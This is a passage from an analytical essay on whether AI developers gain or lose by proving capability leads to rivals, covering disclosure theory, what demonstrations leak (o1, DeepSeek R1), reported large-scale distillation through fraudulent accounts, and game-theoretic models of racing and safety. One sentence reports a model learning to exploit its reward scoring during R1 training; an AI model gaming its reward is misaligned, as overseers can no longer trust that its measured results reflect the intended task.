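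In the opening example, developer A has a nine-month lead, and demonstrating it would shorten it by three months. A should go ahead, because its lead exceeds the six-month threshold for a demonstration with that effect. A would then have a six-month lead that B believes, whereas if A stayed silent, B would assume the lead was three months.

But A might have preferred that nobody could prove a lead, because B would then have assumed a lead of 6 months without A giving anything away. When proving a lead uses up 2 months of it, only developers with leads above 8 months end up better off than they would if proof were impossible. A developer with a lead of 7 months is left with 5 after proving it, which is worse than the 6 B would have assumed. It proves its lead anyway, because B would now take its silence to mean a lead of 2 months. Proof can't raise B's estimate on average, since B's estimates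 are already right on average, so it only uses up some of the lead.

Averages may be the wrong measure, though. Suppose B will give up only if it is convinced that A's remaining lead is at least 7 months. B never gives up without proof, but if A loses 2 months of its lead by proving it, B gives up whenever the original lead is at least 9 months, which happens a quarter of the time. Real rivals may not behave this way, but if they do, a leader may find the loss worthwhile.

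The cost of disclosure can also change with time. Zhu points out that if the cost falls, the threshold falls with it, which could help explain why firms report some news late. An AI developer has less to lose from describing a method once its rivals have found it themselves. It may therefore prove a capability months after achieving it, when the proof is weaker evidence of its present lead.

Disclosure can hurt the lab that discloses, which also explains why outsiders couldn't tell whether Anthropic stayed out of OpenAI's public work on open mathematical problems out of discretion or weakness.

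### Other reasons silence is hard to read

Unravelling also fails if A can fake the evidence. A weak developer would then produce the same evidence as a strong one, and B would have to discount both. In Grossman's model, buyers treat a claim that the seller won't guarantee as if the seller had said nothing. Test scores can mislead even without outright fraud, since a developer can train its model on public test questions. A rival that knows this will give little weight to a good score on a public test, even one earned honestly.

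B may also be unsure whether A has any evidence to show. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, used this kind of uncertainty to explain why managers withhold news even when releasing it would not harm the business. Some managers have no news, and investors cannot tell them apart from managers who are hiding bad news. Suppose proof is free, but B thinks there is a 50% chance that A has the evidence. If the other assumptions stay the same, developers that have the evidence but lead by less than about 5 months will keep quiet. If B is 90% sure, only those with leads below about 2.9 months will. Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* similarly found that firms are willing to reveal worse news when investors are more likely to know whether a firm has news.

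AI developers have unusually good excuses for offering no evidence of a lead. Developer A can test its own model, but its lead also depends on developer B's internal models, which it has never seen, so A may not know whether it is ahead. Legal restrictions can also be an excuse. For example, the quiet period may explain why Anthropic hasn't published log-perplexity figures. If Anthropic stays silent after that period ends, its silence will be somewhat more revealing.

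Some leaders would rather have rivals underestimate them. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (Song and Zhao, 2018) models two firms racing to develop a product in two stages. Neither firm knows at the start whether the first stage is possible, and each month of trying costs money. A firm that solves the first stage can either announce the solution and take the credit, which lets its rival start on the second stage too, or keep quiet and work on the second stage alone.

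Song and Zhao found that a firm announces an early success but hides a later one. Early in the race, the rival is far from giving up, so the firm does better to claim the reward before the rival solves the stage too. Later, the rival has failed for a long time without hearing of any success, and it begins to suspect that the problem is impossible. A firm in that position eventually quits, so if the successful firm says nothing, its rival may soon drop out.

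An AI developer with a surprising new training method is in much the same position, because rivals who saw proof that the method works would know it is worth looking for. A state that fears preventive action has another reason to look weaker than it is. In either case, the weakest developers and some of the strongest may all stay silent, so B would be making a serious mistake if it took silence as a sign of weakness.

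### Showing investors and competitors the same evidence

In the threshold example, A had to prove its whole lead or none of it, at a fixed price. *Innovation and Communication* (Bhattacharya and Ritter, 1983) studies firms that are competing to innovate and reveal part of what they know. A firm with valuable private knowledge wants others to recognize its value, but the only convincing ways to communicate it also give competitors something useful, which makes the remaining secret worth less. In Bhattacharya and Ritter's 1980 version of the model, the firm is issuing new shares to pay for an investment and cannot openly tell potential investors what it knows.

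Partial disclosure can persuade investors that a developer is ahead. Suppose one developer has ten unpublished training methods and another has two, and each method would save a rival one month. If both publish two methods, the first still has eight, while the second has given away its whole advantage. The weaker developer would be reluctant to publish both, and a developer with only one method couldn't publish two. Investors who see a company publish two good methods can therefore infer that it probably has more. The publication is verifiable disclosure, because experts can test the methods, and a costly signal, because publishing them would hurt a weaker company more. It also saves competitors two months.

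OpenAI and Anthropic faced a version of this problem when they were preparing to sell shares to the public, since rivals can read whatever a company tells the stock market. A company can sometimes get around it by showing evidence to a few investors in confidence, but that doesn't help when it wants to convince its competitors. Anton and Yao, in *Patents, Invalidity, and the Strategic Transmission of Enabling Information*, consider an innovator in this position, whose patent might not survive a challenge in court. If competitors don't know how capable the innovator is, for example how cheaply it can produce, it may gain by revealing enough to show them its strength.

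### When the ability to prove strength does harm

In the threshold example, A lost some of its lead on average because proof leaked information. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, October 2026) shows that the ability to prove strength can leave a party much worse off even if proof is free and leaks nothing else. In its example, a defender is equally likely to be strong or weak. The attacker doesn't know which, and chooses between a major attack, a minor attack and no attack. The table gives the payoffs to both sides.

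| Attacker's choice | If the defender is strong | If the defender is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Major attack | Defender 0, attacker −2 | Defender −10, attacker 3 |
| Minor attack | Defender 2, attacker 1 | Defender 2, attacker 2 |
| No attack | Defender 3, attacker 2 | Defender 3, attacker 0 |

If the attacker can learn nothing, its expected payoff is 0.5 from a major attack, 1.5 from a minor one and 1 from not attacking, so it chooses the minor attack. The defender then gets 2, whether strong or weak.

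Now suppose that an AI adviser knows the defender's strength, wants to help the defender and can publicly prove what it knows. If the defender is strong, the adviser will prove it, because the attacker will then leave the defender alone and the defender will get 3. So the attacker can infer that a defender whose adviser stays silent must be weak, and it responds with a major attack, which leaves the weak defender with −10. The defender's average payoff falls from 2 to −3.5, even though the adviser is competent, honest and on the defender's side.

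Mattsson and colleagues chose the payoffs to show that this can happen, and don't suggest that it always does. But the result doesn't require a payoff as extreme as −10. With the other payoffs unchanged, the defender does worse on average whenever a weak defender would get less than 1 from a major attack. The strong defender gains only one point from proving its strength, so the weak one's loss doesn't have to be large to outweigh that gain.

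The defender could avoid the loss if the adviser committed itself to silence before learning whether the defender was strong. Otherwise, the adviser will speak up whenever it has good news. States that agreed never to prove their AI leads would have the same difficulty, because the agreement would have to bind a state that had just discovered it was far ahead. A state with a long lead would therefore welcome a method of proof that revealed no secrets. But the method could be dangerous for a state with a short lead and a hostile rival, because that state could no longer explain its silence as a way of protecting its secrets.

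## What a demonstration teaches rivals

Leakage is the difference between two catch-up times. If developer B would have needed T₀ months to match developer A's present capability, and needs only T₁ months after seeing the demonstration, then

leakage = T₀ − T₁

T₀ and T₁ both start at the moment of the demonstration, so the months that pass anyway don't count as leakage. Each is an average over the ways B's research might go. The same demonstration can leak six months to one rival and nothing to another that already knew what it revealed. Leakage can be negative if a demonstration sends B's researchers in the wrong direction.

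The table lists what B might learn, from the least specific to the most.

| What B learns | Demonstrations that expose it | What B still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| The capability is possible | Any convincing one, even a bare test score | Find a method and build the model |
| When A achieved it, and at what cost | Dated results, budgets, progress curves | The same, with a better idea of the price |
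| Which approach worked | Technical announcements, remarks to investors or inspectors | Work out the details and train |
| The model's answers | Public access, published transcripts, trials by outsiders | Collect enough answers and train on them |
| Algorithmic secrets | Full technical papers, inspection of code or training records | Find the data and computing power, and train |
| Weights | Handing over the model, or running it where others can copy it | Run it |

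A cannot keep B from learning that the capability is possible, because any proof of A's lead also proves that the capability exists. A has some control over everything else in the table.

### What a hint is worth

Suppose B knows of three approaches to a capability that A already has. Each takes six months to try and exactly one works, but B doesn't know which, so it tries them one at a time in random order. B is equally likely to succeed after 6, 12 or 18 months, so its expected catch-up time is 12 months. If B learns which approach worked for A, even from a single sentence in a press release, it starts with that one and catches up in 6 months, which is 6 months sooner on average.

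News of a failure also helps rivals. If B learns that one approach doesn't work, it has two left and needs 9 months on average, so the leakage is 3 months. But a rival rich enough to try all three approaches at once would need 6 months with or without a hint, though learning which approach works would cut its research bill by two-thirds.

Now suppose B thinks there is only a 20% chance that one of the approaches would work, instead of knowing that one would. Each attempt costs $100 million, and success would be worth $1 billion. If B kept going until it succeeded or ran out of approaches, it would spend $280 million on average for an expected return of $200 million, so B doesn't try.

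Then A demonstrates the capability without revealing anything about the method. If B is sure that A used one of the three approaches, it can now expect to spend $200 million to gain a guaranteed $1 billion, and it starts at once. If B would otherwise have waited two years for research to get cheaper, learning that the capability is possible cuts its catch-up time from 36 months to 12. This saves B 24 months, four times what it would save by learning which approach worked.

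Learning the cost can have the same effect. If B found out that an attempt costs $10 million instead of $100 million, the search would cost it $28 million on average, and a one-in-five chance of success would easily justify that. A demonstration can also stop B from giving up halfway. After two failures, a rival that initially saw a 20% chance of success would put the chance that the last approach works below 8%, while a rival that had seen the demonstration would know that the last approach must work.

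### Is knowing that it can be done most of the secret?

The main secret of an invention can be that it is possible, as people often say of the atomic bomb. This was true in the arithmetic above because B would otherwise have waited, but it would be false for a rival that was already working on the problem and expected to succeed. Many AI companies now assume that their models will sooner or later learn almost anything, so one more impressive result may tell them little.

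OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, offers a historical test of what a demonstration teaches rivals. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (September 2024) introduced the model, which works through a problem in writing, called a chain of thought, before it answers. On AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems on average, while the earlier GPT-4o solved 12%.

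When OpenAI announced o1, it showed that this was possible and also named the approach, large-scale reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for good results. It reported that o1 improved steadily with more of this training and with more time to think. But it didn't show users the raw chains of thought, citing competitive advantage as one reason. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison took this to mean that OpenAI didn't want other companies to train their models on o1's reasoning.

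Outsiders who knew all this still had trouble finding the method. *O1 Replication Journey* (2024), an academic project to reproduce o1, began by collecting possible approaches. One of its attempts built trees of possible reasoning steps and used a second model to score them. In December, *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024) repeated OpenAI's statement that reinforcement learning was the main technique, but its own roadmap to o1 also gave search a large role.

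DeepSeek tried some of the same approaches. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), early in its work on the reasoning model R1, DeepSeek tried rewarding individual steps and tried a tree search, then dropped both. It was hard to define a step or judge whether one was correct, and the model learned to exploit the scoring. A rival that knew of these failures could have avoided repeating them, as in the three-approaches example.

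The method that worked was simpler. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe an experimental version, R1-Zero, that earned rewards only for correct final answers and for setting out its work in the required format. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. The training algorithm gave each answer i a reward rᵢ and compared it with the rest of the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

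If correct answers earn 1, wrong answers earn 0, and 4 of the 16 answers are correct, each correct answer scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the model more likely to write answers like those with positive scores. R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

DeepSeek caught up quickly. In November 2024, about two months after OpenAI announced o1, DeepSeek released a preview of R1. According to *Reasoning Revealed*, it performed about as well as the preview of o1 and let users read its reasoning. The full R1 followed in January 2025. *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* reports that the model beat o1 on 5 of 11 benchmarks in DeepSeek's own tests.

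How much of this speed was leakage depends on what DeepSeek would have done without the announcement. OpenAI had kept o1 private for ten months, by Redwood Research's account, and DeepSeek matched it within about four months of the announcement. DeepSeek may already have been close, since its researchers had published the group-comparison algorithm earlier in 2024, before o1 was public. If they would have applied it to reasoning that autumn anyway, they discovered the method independently and nothing leaked. But the announcement may have persuaded them to bet on reinforcement learning sooner, in which case the leakage amounted to the few months they saved.

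A third possibility is that DeepSeek trained R1 on OpenAI's answers. That would be imitation, which OpenAI could have prevented by withholding access to its model while still making the same announcement. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that DeepSeek told the paper's referees that R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues concede that the web pages used to train the underlying model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but say that DeepSeek did not include them deliberately.

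The R1-Zero experiment partly supports DeepSeek. No other model's answers went into that stage of training, so they can't directly explain the jump from 15.6% to 77.9%. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at Hugging Face who refereed the paper, told Scientific American that other labs' attempts to reproduce the work suggest the recipe is good enough without copying. That is evidence that DeepSeek didn't need to copy o1, but it can't rule out some copying.

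R1 also shows that knowing something is possible mainly helps rivals that already have the means to build it. If all 16 of the model's answers to a question are wrong, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing from that question. The base model must therefore already be able to solve some hard problems. The method also needs many problems with checkable answers and a lot of computing power. DeepSeek had all of these, so it needed little more than the right idea. Knowing that o1 was possible gave rivals without them only a small part of what they needed.

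### Learning from a model's answers

Distillation allows a rival to benefit from a method without discovering it. It usually goes like this:

1. The rival writes or collects questions that call for the skill it wants.
2. It sends them to the stronger model, known as the teacher, and saves the answers with as much of the reasoning as it can get.
3. It discards bad answers, for instance by running the code or checking the arithmetic.
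4. It trains its own model, the student, to predict the remaining answers token by token, so that the student becomes more likely to write what the teacher wrote.
5. It tests the student and asks the teacher more questions where the student is weak.

Distillation can take only a few thousand answers. NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. The review describes a November 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, in which researchers selected about 5,000 answers from o1 and had a cheaper OpenAI model translate them. They trained an Alibaba model on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages. The *O1 Replication Journey* project also turned to distillation that month. *O1 Replication Journey -- Part 2* (2024) calls the method a "shortcut" and reports using it to surpass o1's preview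 version.

Hiding the chain of thought had not prevented this. OpenAI had taught o1 to repeat useful ideas from its hidden reasoning in the visible answer, to make up for what users couldn't see. Hiding the reasoning probably still helped, because a student model learns much more from a long explanation than from a result. The answer to an AIME problem is a whole number from 0 to 999, and a rival can look up the answers to past competitions anyway. The reasoning behind an answer may run to thousands of tokens, and the student can learn from each one. A leader that publishes only its score on such a test gives rivals almost nothing to distil.

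*Scaling of Search and Learning* points out that the teacher's ability limits what a student can learn by imitation. This limit does little to protect a leader, because a rival only has to match the teacher to catch up. Keeping the model internal protects it better, because rivals can't distil a model they can't query. That protection lasts until the developer starts showing people the model's answers.

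### The dispute over Chinese distillation

In February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each said that others had been distilling their models. Lawfare reports that, by Anthropic's figures, Chinese labs had 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of fewer than 700 per account, which a busy programmer could easily exceed.

The American government took up the complaint. In April, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that distillation lets foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory accusing six Chinese companies of distilling American models: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba,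 MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* quotes the agencies calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy.

The advisory alleges that Moonshot distilled 18 American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5, to train its Kimi models. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) adds that MiniMax allegedly extracted chains of thought, and that Z.AI took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus. According to *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (Help Net Security, 2026), the companies spread their requests over pools of paid accounts and bought access from resellers who hid where the requests came from. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew what the companies were doing.

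The advisory also contradicts DeepSeek's account of R1, saying that DeepSeek used data from American models to help train R1 and V3, the model R1 was built on. CyberScoop's list of the models involved includes Grok 4, which came out months after R1, so at least part of the accusation must concern later work. The agencies also object to the widely reported figure of $5.6 million for DeepSeek's training because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. If they are right, the figure misled anyone who took it as the cost of catching up.

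China rejects the accusation. *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* (Shepard, 2026) quotes an embassy spokesperson who called it a "deliberate attack on China's development and progress in the AI industry". In talks in July, according to Reuters, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments. Distillation is indeed not illegal, and developers everywhere use it, as the American agencies acknowledge. The agencies object to its scale and the evasion of access rules. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to build competing ones.

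Sources disagree about how much distillation has narrowed the gap, which is a separate question from whether it is fair. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have caught up as much as they have. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three have an interest in their answer, and Reuters does not report any of them estimating the effect in months.

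The published evidence shows much more clearly that distillation happened than what it achieved. A count of tokens or accounts can't be converted into catch-up time, since 5,000 well-chosen answers may help a rival more than a million routine ones. Others have used R1's recipe successfully, which suggests that Chinese developers could have made at least some of their progress without answers from American models. Researchers could learn more by checking whether Chinese models fall further behind once American companies block distillation, but that effect will be hard to separate from the effect of the chip restrictions that Washington tightened in November 2026.

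### Showing answers to a few people

A leaks less by letting thirty chosen experts try its internal model than by opening the model to the public. A knows who the experts are, can record every question, and can refuse anyone who seems to be collecting training data. On a public service, a distiller can hide among millions of customers. The American agencies advise developers to watch for signs such as accounts that run day and night or new subscriptions that reach their limits immediately, but a distiller with enough accounts can avoid showing either sign.

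The small number of answers alone gives little protection. If each of the thirty experts asked 150 questions, they would get 4,500 answers, nearly as many as the Shanghai researchers took from o1. A is safer mainly because the experts have no rival model to train and have promised not to pass the answers on. It can reduce the risk further by hiding the chain of thought, or by showing the experts only scores.

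*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* warns that even leaked evaluation results could point competitors to research directions they would not have thought promising. It therefore advises that, by default, the British and American institutes not share pre-release results with their foreign counterparts. It gives the same advice about weights and algorithmic secrets.

Open access can also fail to prove a lead, because B can't be sure that a public account gives it A's real model. The agencies recommend that developers secretly give suspected distillers worse answers or send their questions to a weaker model. If B gets poor answers, it may conclude that A is bluffing. A doesn't need these measures when it shows the model to chosen experts, but B then has to trust the experts' account of what they saw.

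### Secrets and weights

An algorithmic secret can fit on one line, as the formula behind R1 does. A is most likely to give away such a secret when somebody asks how it got its results. An inspector who reads the training code to check that A didn't cheat on a test will also see how A trained the model. Secrets can also leak without a demonstration. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* mentions a former Google employee whom prosecutors charged in 2024 with stealing AI trade secrets.

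DeepSeek published R1's method, many of the exact settings and the weights. Huan Sun, a researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that almost all 2025 work applying reinforcement learning to language models might have been inspired by R1 in one way or another. Releasing the weights made DeepSeek's claims unusually easy to believe, since anyone could download the model and test it. It also meant that any rival with enough chips could run the same model the same day.

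A rival would gain the most from the model's weights. In the three-approaches example, obtaining them would save it the whole 12 months if it could run the model, which may take a while for a rival short of chips. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that it is much easier for a government to keep chips from a buyer than to keep trained models from one. A state that stole A's weights but had few chips could run only a few copies of the model, and might use it much less than A does.

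The thief would also have A's model without knowing how A made it, so A could regain its lead with the next one. The Cipher Brief's article gives two reasons not to rely on this. A stolen internal model might be good enough at AI research to help build its own successor. The thief could also use it to train smaller, cheaper models, with no account limits on how many questions the thief could ask it.

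## Whether rivals who believe in the lead race less

Developer A usually wants to prove its lead in the hope that developer B will then race less hard. The argument has four steps:

1. B learns that it is far behind A.
2. B concludes that it will probably lose.
3. B spends less on the race, or takes fewer risks to win it.
4. A no longer has B at its heels, so it can afford more safety work.

Any of these steps can fail. A's evidence might show B that the gap is smaller than B feared. B may have good reasons to continue even if it expects to lose, and a state in B's position may prefer to attack. A may not slow down if a third developer is close behind it.

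### Why a laggard might give up

In the 1980s, Harris and Vickers studied how firms that fall behind get discouraged, using models of research races in which each firm can see its rival's progress (noted in Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin*, 2026). Suppose A is ahead of B, winning is worth $10 billion, and staying in the race will cost B another $2 billion. If B thinks it has a 40% chance of winning, it expects to win $4 billion on average and carries on. If A persuades B that the chance is only 10%, B expects $1 billion, which is less than the cost of staying in, and drops out.

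This assumes that the loser gets nothing. If coming second is worth $3 billion, B can expect $3.7 billion even with a 10% chance of winning, so it stays in. B is also harder to discourage once it has paid for its data centres, because quitting no longer saves that money.

By Epoch AI's measure, Chinese models have trailed the American frontier since 2023, but a gap of about seven months has evidently not discouraged companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot from building new ones. They may expect to catch up, though, and a two-year gap might discourage them.

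### When knowing the gap makes a race more dangerous

B may also respond to bad news by taking more risks. In *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled a race to build the first powerful AI, in which each team can improve its chances of winning by skimping on safety. They found that more teams and more enmity between them can increase the danger of a disaster. They were surprised to find that information about the teams' capabilities can also increase it.

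Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) built on this model in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*. In their two-developer version, each developer has a capability x and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a developer down, so its performance in the race is x − s. The winner's technology works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to both sides. If it works, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − η, where η is the enmity between them, or how much a developer minds losing.

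Suppose, as Armstrong and colleagues did, that the better performer always wins, and that both developers know A's lead in capability, Δ. There is a limit to how far B will cut its safety. If B loses, it can expect (1 − η)s_A, so it would rather lose than win with a safety level below that. A can therefore raise its own safety until its performance only just matches the best that B is willing to do:

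x_A − s_A = x_B − (1 − η)s_A, which gives s_A = Δ/η (up to a maximum of 1)

With an enmity of 0.8, a lead of 0.2 allows A a safety level of only 0.25, which means a 75% chance of disaster. With a lead of 0.8 or more, A can be completely safe. So in this model the four-step argument works when the lead is large but fails badly when it is small.

Secrecy has the opposite pattern, as a simple case of the model shows. Suppose enmity is complete (η = 1) and each developer's capability is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 4. A developer that knows only its own capability then does best to choose a safety level of half that capability, up to a maximum of 1.

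| | A's capability | B's capability | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A narrow lead | 3.0 | 2.7 | 0% | 70% |
| A wide lead | 1.5 | 0.2 | 25% | 0% |
| Average over all pairs | | | 8% | 23% |

The average explains how *Racing to the precipice* could find that information increases the risk. If capabilities are public, the danger comes from the 44% of pairs in which the developers are within 1 of each other. If capabilities are private, it comes from only the 25% of pairs in which both developers are below 2.

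### How much luck there is in the race

Emery-Xu and colleagues objected that the better performer doesn't always win a research race, because discovery involves luck. They gave A the following chance of winning, where k is each developer's performance:

P(A wins) = e^(m·k_A) / (e^(m·k_A) + e^(m·k_B))

The number m measures how decisive the race is. If m is 0, each side has an even chance whatever it does. As m grows, the better performer becomes more likely to win, and in the limit it always wins, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model. If two developers are level and one cuts its safety by 0.1, that developer's chance of winning rises from 50% to 88% when m is 20. When m is 2, it rises only to 55%, which is hardly worth the extra risk of a disaster.

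They then compared three states of information: developers know nobody's capability, not even their own; each knows only its own (private information); or everyone knows everyone's (public information). When the race is mostly luck, all three are safe, because nobody gains by cutting corners. In moderately decisive races, private information is the most dangerous. Public information becomes the most dangerous only in highly decisive races, with the switch at m = 6 in the case they plotted. Knowing nobody's capability is never more dangerous than private information.

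Private information is worse in the middle because luck makes the most difference in a close race. Developers that know they are level soon lose their reason to skimp on safety as m falls. A developer that knows only its own capability has to consider rivals of every strength, and a bit more luck hardly changes who wins against most of them because the gap is too wide. It therefore raises its safety more slowly, and a weak developer that fears it is behind keeps taking risks.

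It is hard to say how decisive the race in AI is. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that a race is highly decisive when developers can foresee how their efforts will turn into success. OpenAI's log-perplexity scores have improved fairly steadily, but Pachocki could not tell in advance which abilities would come with better scores. If AI systems take over most AI research, a small lead might grow quickly, and proof that two developers are nearly level would then be more dangerous than it is today.

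Armstrong and colleagues assumed that only the winner can cause a disaster, but a laggard's experiments can go wrong too. Emery-Xu and colleagues also model the case where the loser's safety counts, which weakens the fourth step of the argument. Each developer's own caution then protects it less, so each has less reason to be careful. If both contribute equally to the overall risk, enmity is 0.8 and neither knows its own capability, each chooses a safety level 40% lower than if only the winner's mattered. In their plain-language summary, they add that weaker developers also have a reason to take more care, since their choices now matter even if they lose, but that the temptation to shirk is stronger.

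All these results compare a world where capabilities are secret with one where everybody knows them. A leader deciding whether to reveal its lead has some idea of how large the lead is, so it only needs to know how disclosure would change the risk for a lead of about that size. In the example above, public information is worse on average, but the developer with the wide lead would cut the risk from 25% to zero by making both capabilities public. The developer with the narrow lead would raise the risk from zero to 70%.

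A sensible policy might therefore be to reveal wide leads and hide narrow ones, but silence won't hide a narrow lead if B knows that A could prove a wide one. B will take the silence as a sign that the race is close. Revealing A's capability also creates a situation outside the three states, because B then knows both capabilities while A knows only its own.

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe examine when a laggard will gamble on a risky technology. They find that a laggard that is not very capable, or only moderately hostile, won't use the technology unless it catches up with the leader. A very hostile laggard that is fairly close behind will cut corners to gain an advantage, and in that case the shared risk falls if it draws level. A small lead over a very hostile rival may therefore be more dangerous than no lead.

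### Seeing a rival stop

In the models by Armstrong and colleagues and by Emery-Xu and colleagues, developers choose their level of safety once and can't change it. *Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, lets firms watch each other and respond. Two firms improve their technology at the same speed until they decide to stop, which each can do only once. The danger of a disaster that ends both firms' profits grows as the more advanced firm's technology improves. Beyond a certain point, each firm would like to stop if the other does too.

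This model gives some support to the idea that a leader with no close rival will be more careful. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the firms divide a growing market according to how advanced each is. With one set of numbers, a firm whose rival never made any progress would stop after about 1.9 units of progress. Two firms that are level may go on to 3.5, because each can still take customers from the other.

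If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, neither goes past the point where both would like to. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will notice and stop as well. If the news travels slowly, the firm that stops first falls behind while its rival, unaware, carries on. When the delay is long enough, racing until disaster strikes becomes an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm can do better by stopping alone. In a version of the model with constant danger, this happens when the average delay is longer than

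(λ − α + β) / (rα)

where λ is the yearly rate of disaster, α the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and r the rate at which it discounts the future. Fudenberg and Koh's illustration uses λ = 1, α = 0.5, β = 0.25 and r = 0.1, which gives 15 years. That may sound reassuring, but in this example another year of racing brings a 63% chance of disaster. If λ were 0.6, the critical delay would be 7 years.

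Faster news doesn't always help, however. Two reasonable firms might each fear that the other is reckless and will never stop. They could still agree to stop on the same day, but each would be tempted to carry on until it saw that the other had stopped. The faster the news arrives, the less a firm loses by waiting for it, and the more tempting it is to wait.

With the same numbers, and an 8% chance that the rival is reasonable, the agreement can hold if firms take more than about 2.3 years on average to learn that a rival has stopped. If the average delay is between about 7 months and 2.3 years, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Below 7 months, a firm does better to stop first, because a reasonable rival will follow soon enough to justify the risk. A modest improvement in transparency could therefore destroy the agreement, although a larger improvement would make it unnecessary.

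But the firms in this model start out even, and each learns only one thing about the other, which is whether it has stopped. The results therefore apply more to proving that A has paused than to proving that A is ahead.

### When the leader waits for the laggard

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms, one of which can be ahead, and both can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a constant fraction g of the firms' top speed. There is no danger as long as the more advanced firm does not get ahead of safety research. In this model, pacing, which Amodei and others have called for, means advancing no faster than safety research.

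Pacing can last only if the danger is high enough. Suppose safety research moves at half of top speed, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1. If the rate of disaster while racing is below 0.5, racing is the only equilibrium. Between 0.5 and 1, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and above 1, racing is no longer one. A firm that thinks AI is fairly safe will therefore not pace itself, however transparent its rivals are.

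In the pacing equilibrium, the laggard races at full speed until it catches up, while the leader holds back. In one example, a leader that starts 0.1 ahead moves at half speed, so the laggard catches up after 0.2 units of time, and from then on they advance together. The leader accepts this because it expects the laggard to slow down once they are level. If the leader expects the laggard to race forever, it does slightly better by racing too (a payoff of 0.3448, against 0.3396 for holding back until the laggard catches up).

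This is nearly the reverse of the four-step argument. The race becomes safe because the leader gives up its lead, not because the laggard loses hope of closing it. Knowing the size of its lead may still help the leader decide when it can wait, but a leader that hoped to become safer and stay ahead would not get both.

Hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm sees its rival's capabilities only when the rival releases them, after a fixed delay L. A firm that cheats by racing in secret gains a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival finds out. If g is a half and firms keep their models private for ten months, as OpenAI did with o1, a firm that cheats gains the equivalent of five months' work at top speed. At intermediate levels of danger, pacing lasts only if the delay is short enough. Firms might therefore gain by committing to reveal internal progress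 before release.

Neither of Fudenberg and Koh's models includes leakage. Firms learn how far their rivals have progressed, but this never speeds up their own work. If A's proof of its internal progress saved B three months, A would have to weigh that loss against the benefit of a safer race. The loss would matter less in the pacing equilibrium, where B will catch up anyway, than in a race that A still hoped to win.

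### When belief in a lead makes a rival try harder

Whether B gives up or tries harder may depend on how much it costs B to compete. *Strategically revealing capabilities in General Lotto games* (Paarporn and Brown, 2022) studies a contest in which two players spread their resources over several battlefields, and whoever puts more into a battlefield wins it. B doesn't know whether A is strong or weak. A can send a signal about its strength before B decides how much to invest, at a cost of c per unit.

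In one example, a strong A has resources of 1.2, a weak A has 0.5, and the battlefields are worth 1 in total. If B knows that A has resources X, B's best investment is √(X/(2c)) when c is below 1/(2X), and zero otherwise. The table gives B's best investment at three values of c, assuming B initially thinks a strong A and a weak A are equally likely.

| Cost per unit to B | If B stays unsure | If B learns that A is strong | If B learns that A is weak |
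|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.46 | 1.73 | 1.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.53 |

When investment is cheap, B responds to a strong opponent by investing more, because winning is still worth the expense. When investment is expensive, B stays out unless it learns that A is weak, so a strong A doesn't need to prove anything. Proof of strength discourages B only when the cost is between these extremes, but then it discourages B completely. At a cost of 0.5, A can expect to win 68% of the total value if it always reveals its strength truthfully and 46% if it reveals nothing, averaged over the cases where A is strong and where it is weak. At a cost of 0.2, A does very slightly worse by always revealing its strength than by revealing nothing.

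A would do better still by bluffing. At a cost of 0.5, its best policy is to claim to be strong whenever it is strong and 40% of the time when it is weak, which raises its expected share to 81%. B then stays out whenever A claims to be strong, because the claim is true often enough. Proof that nobody could fake would prevent A from bluffing.

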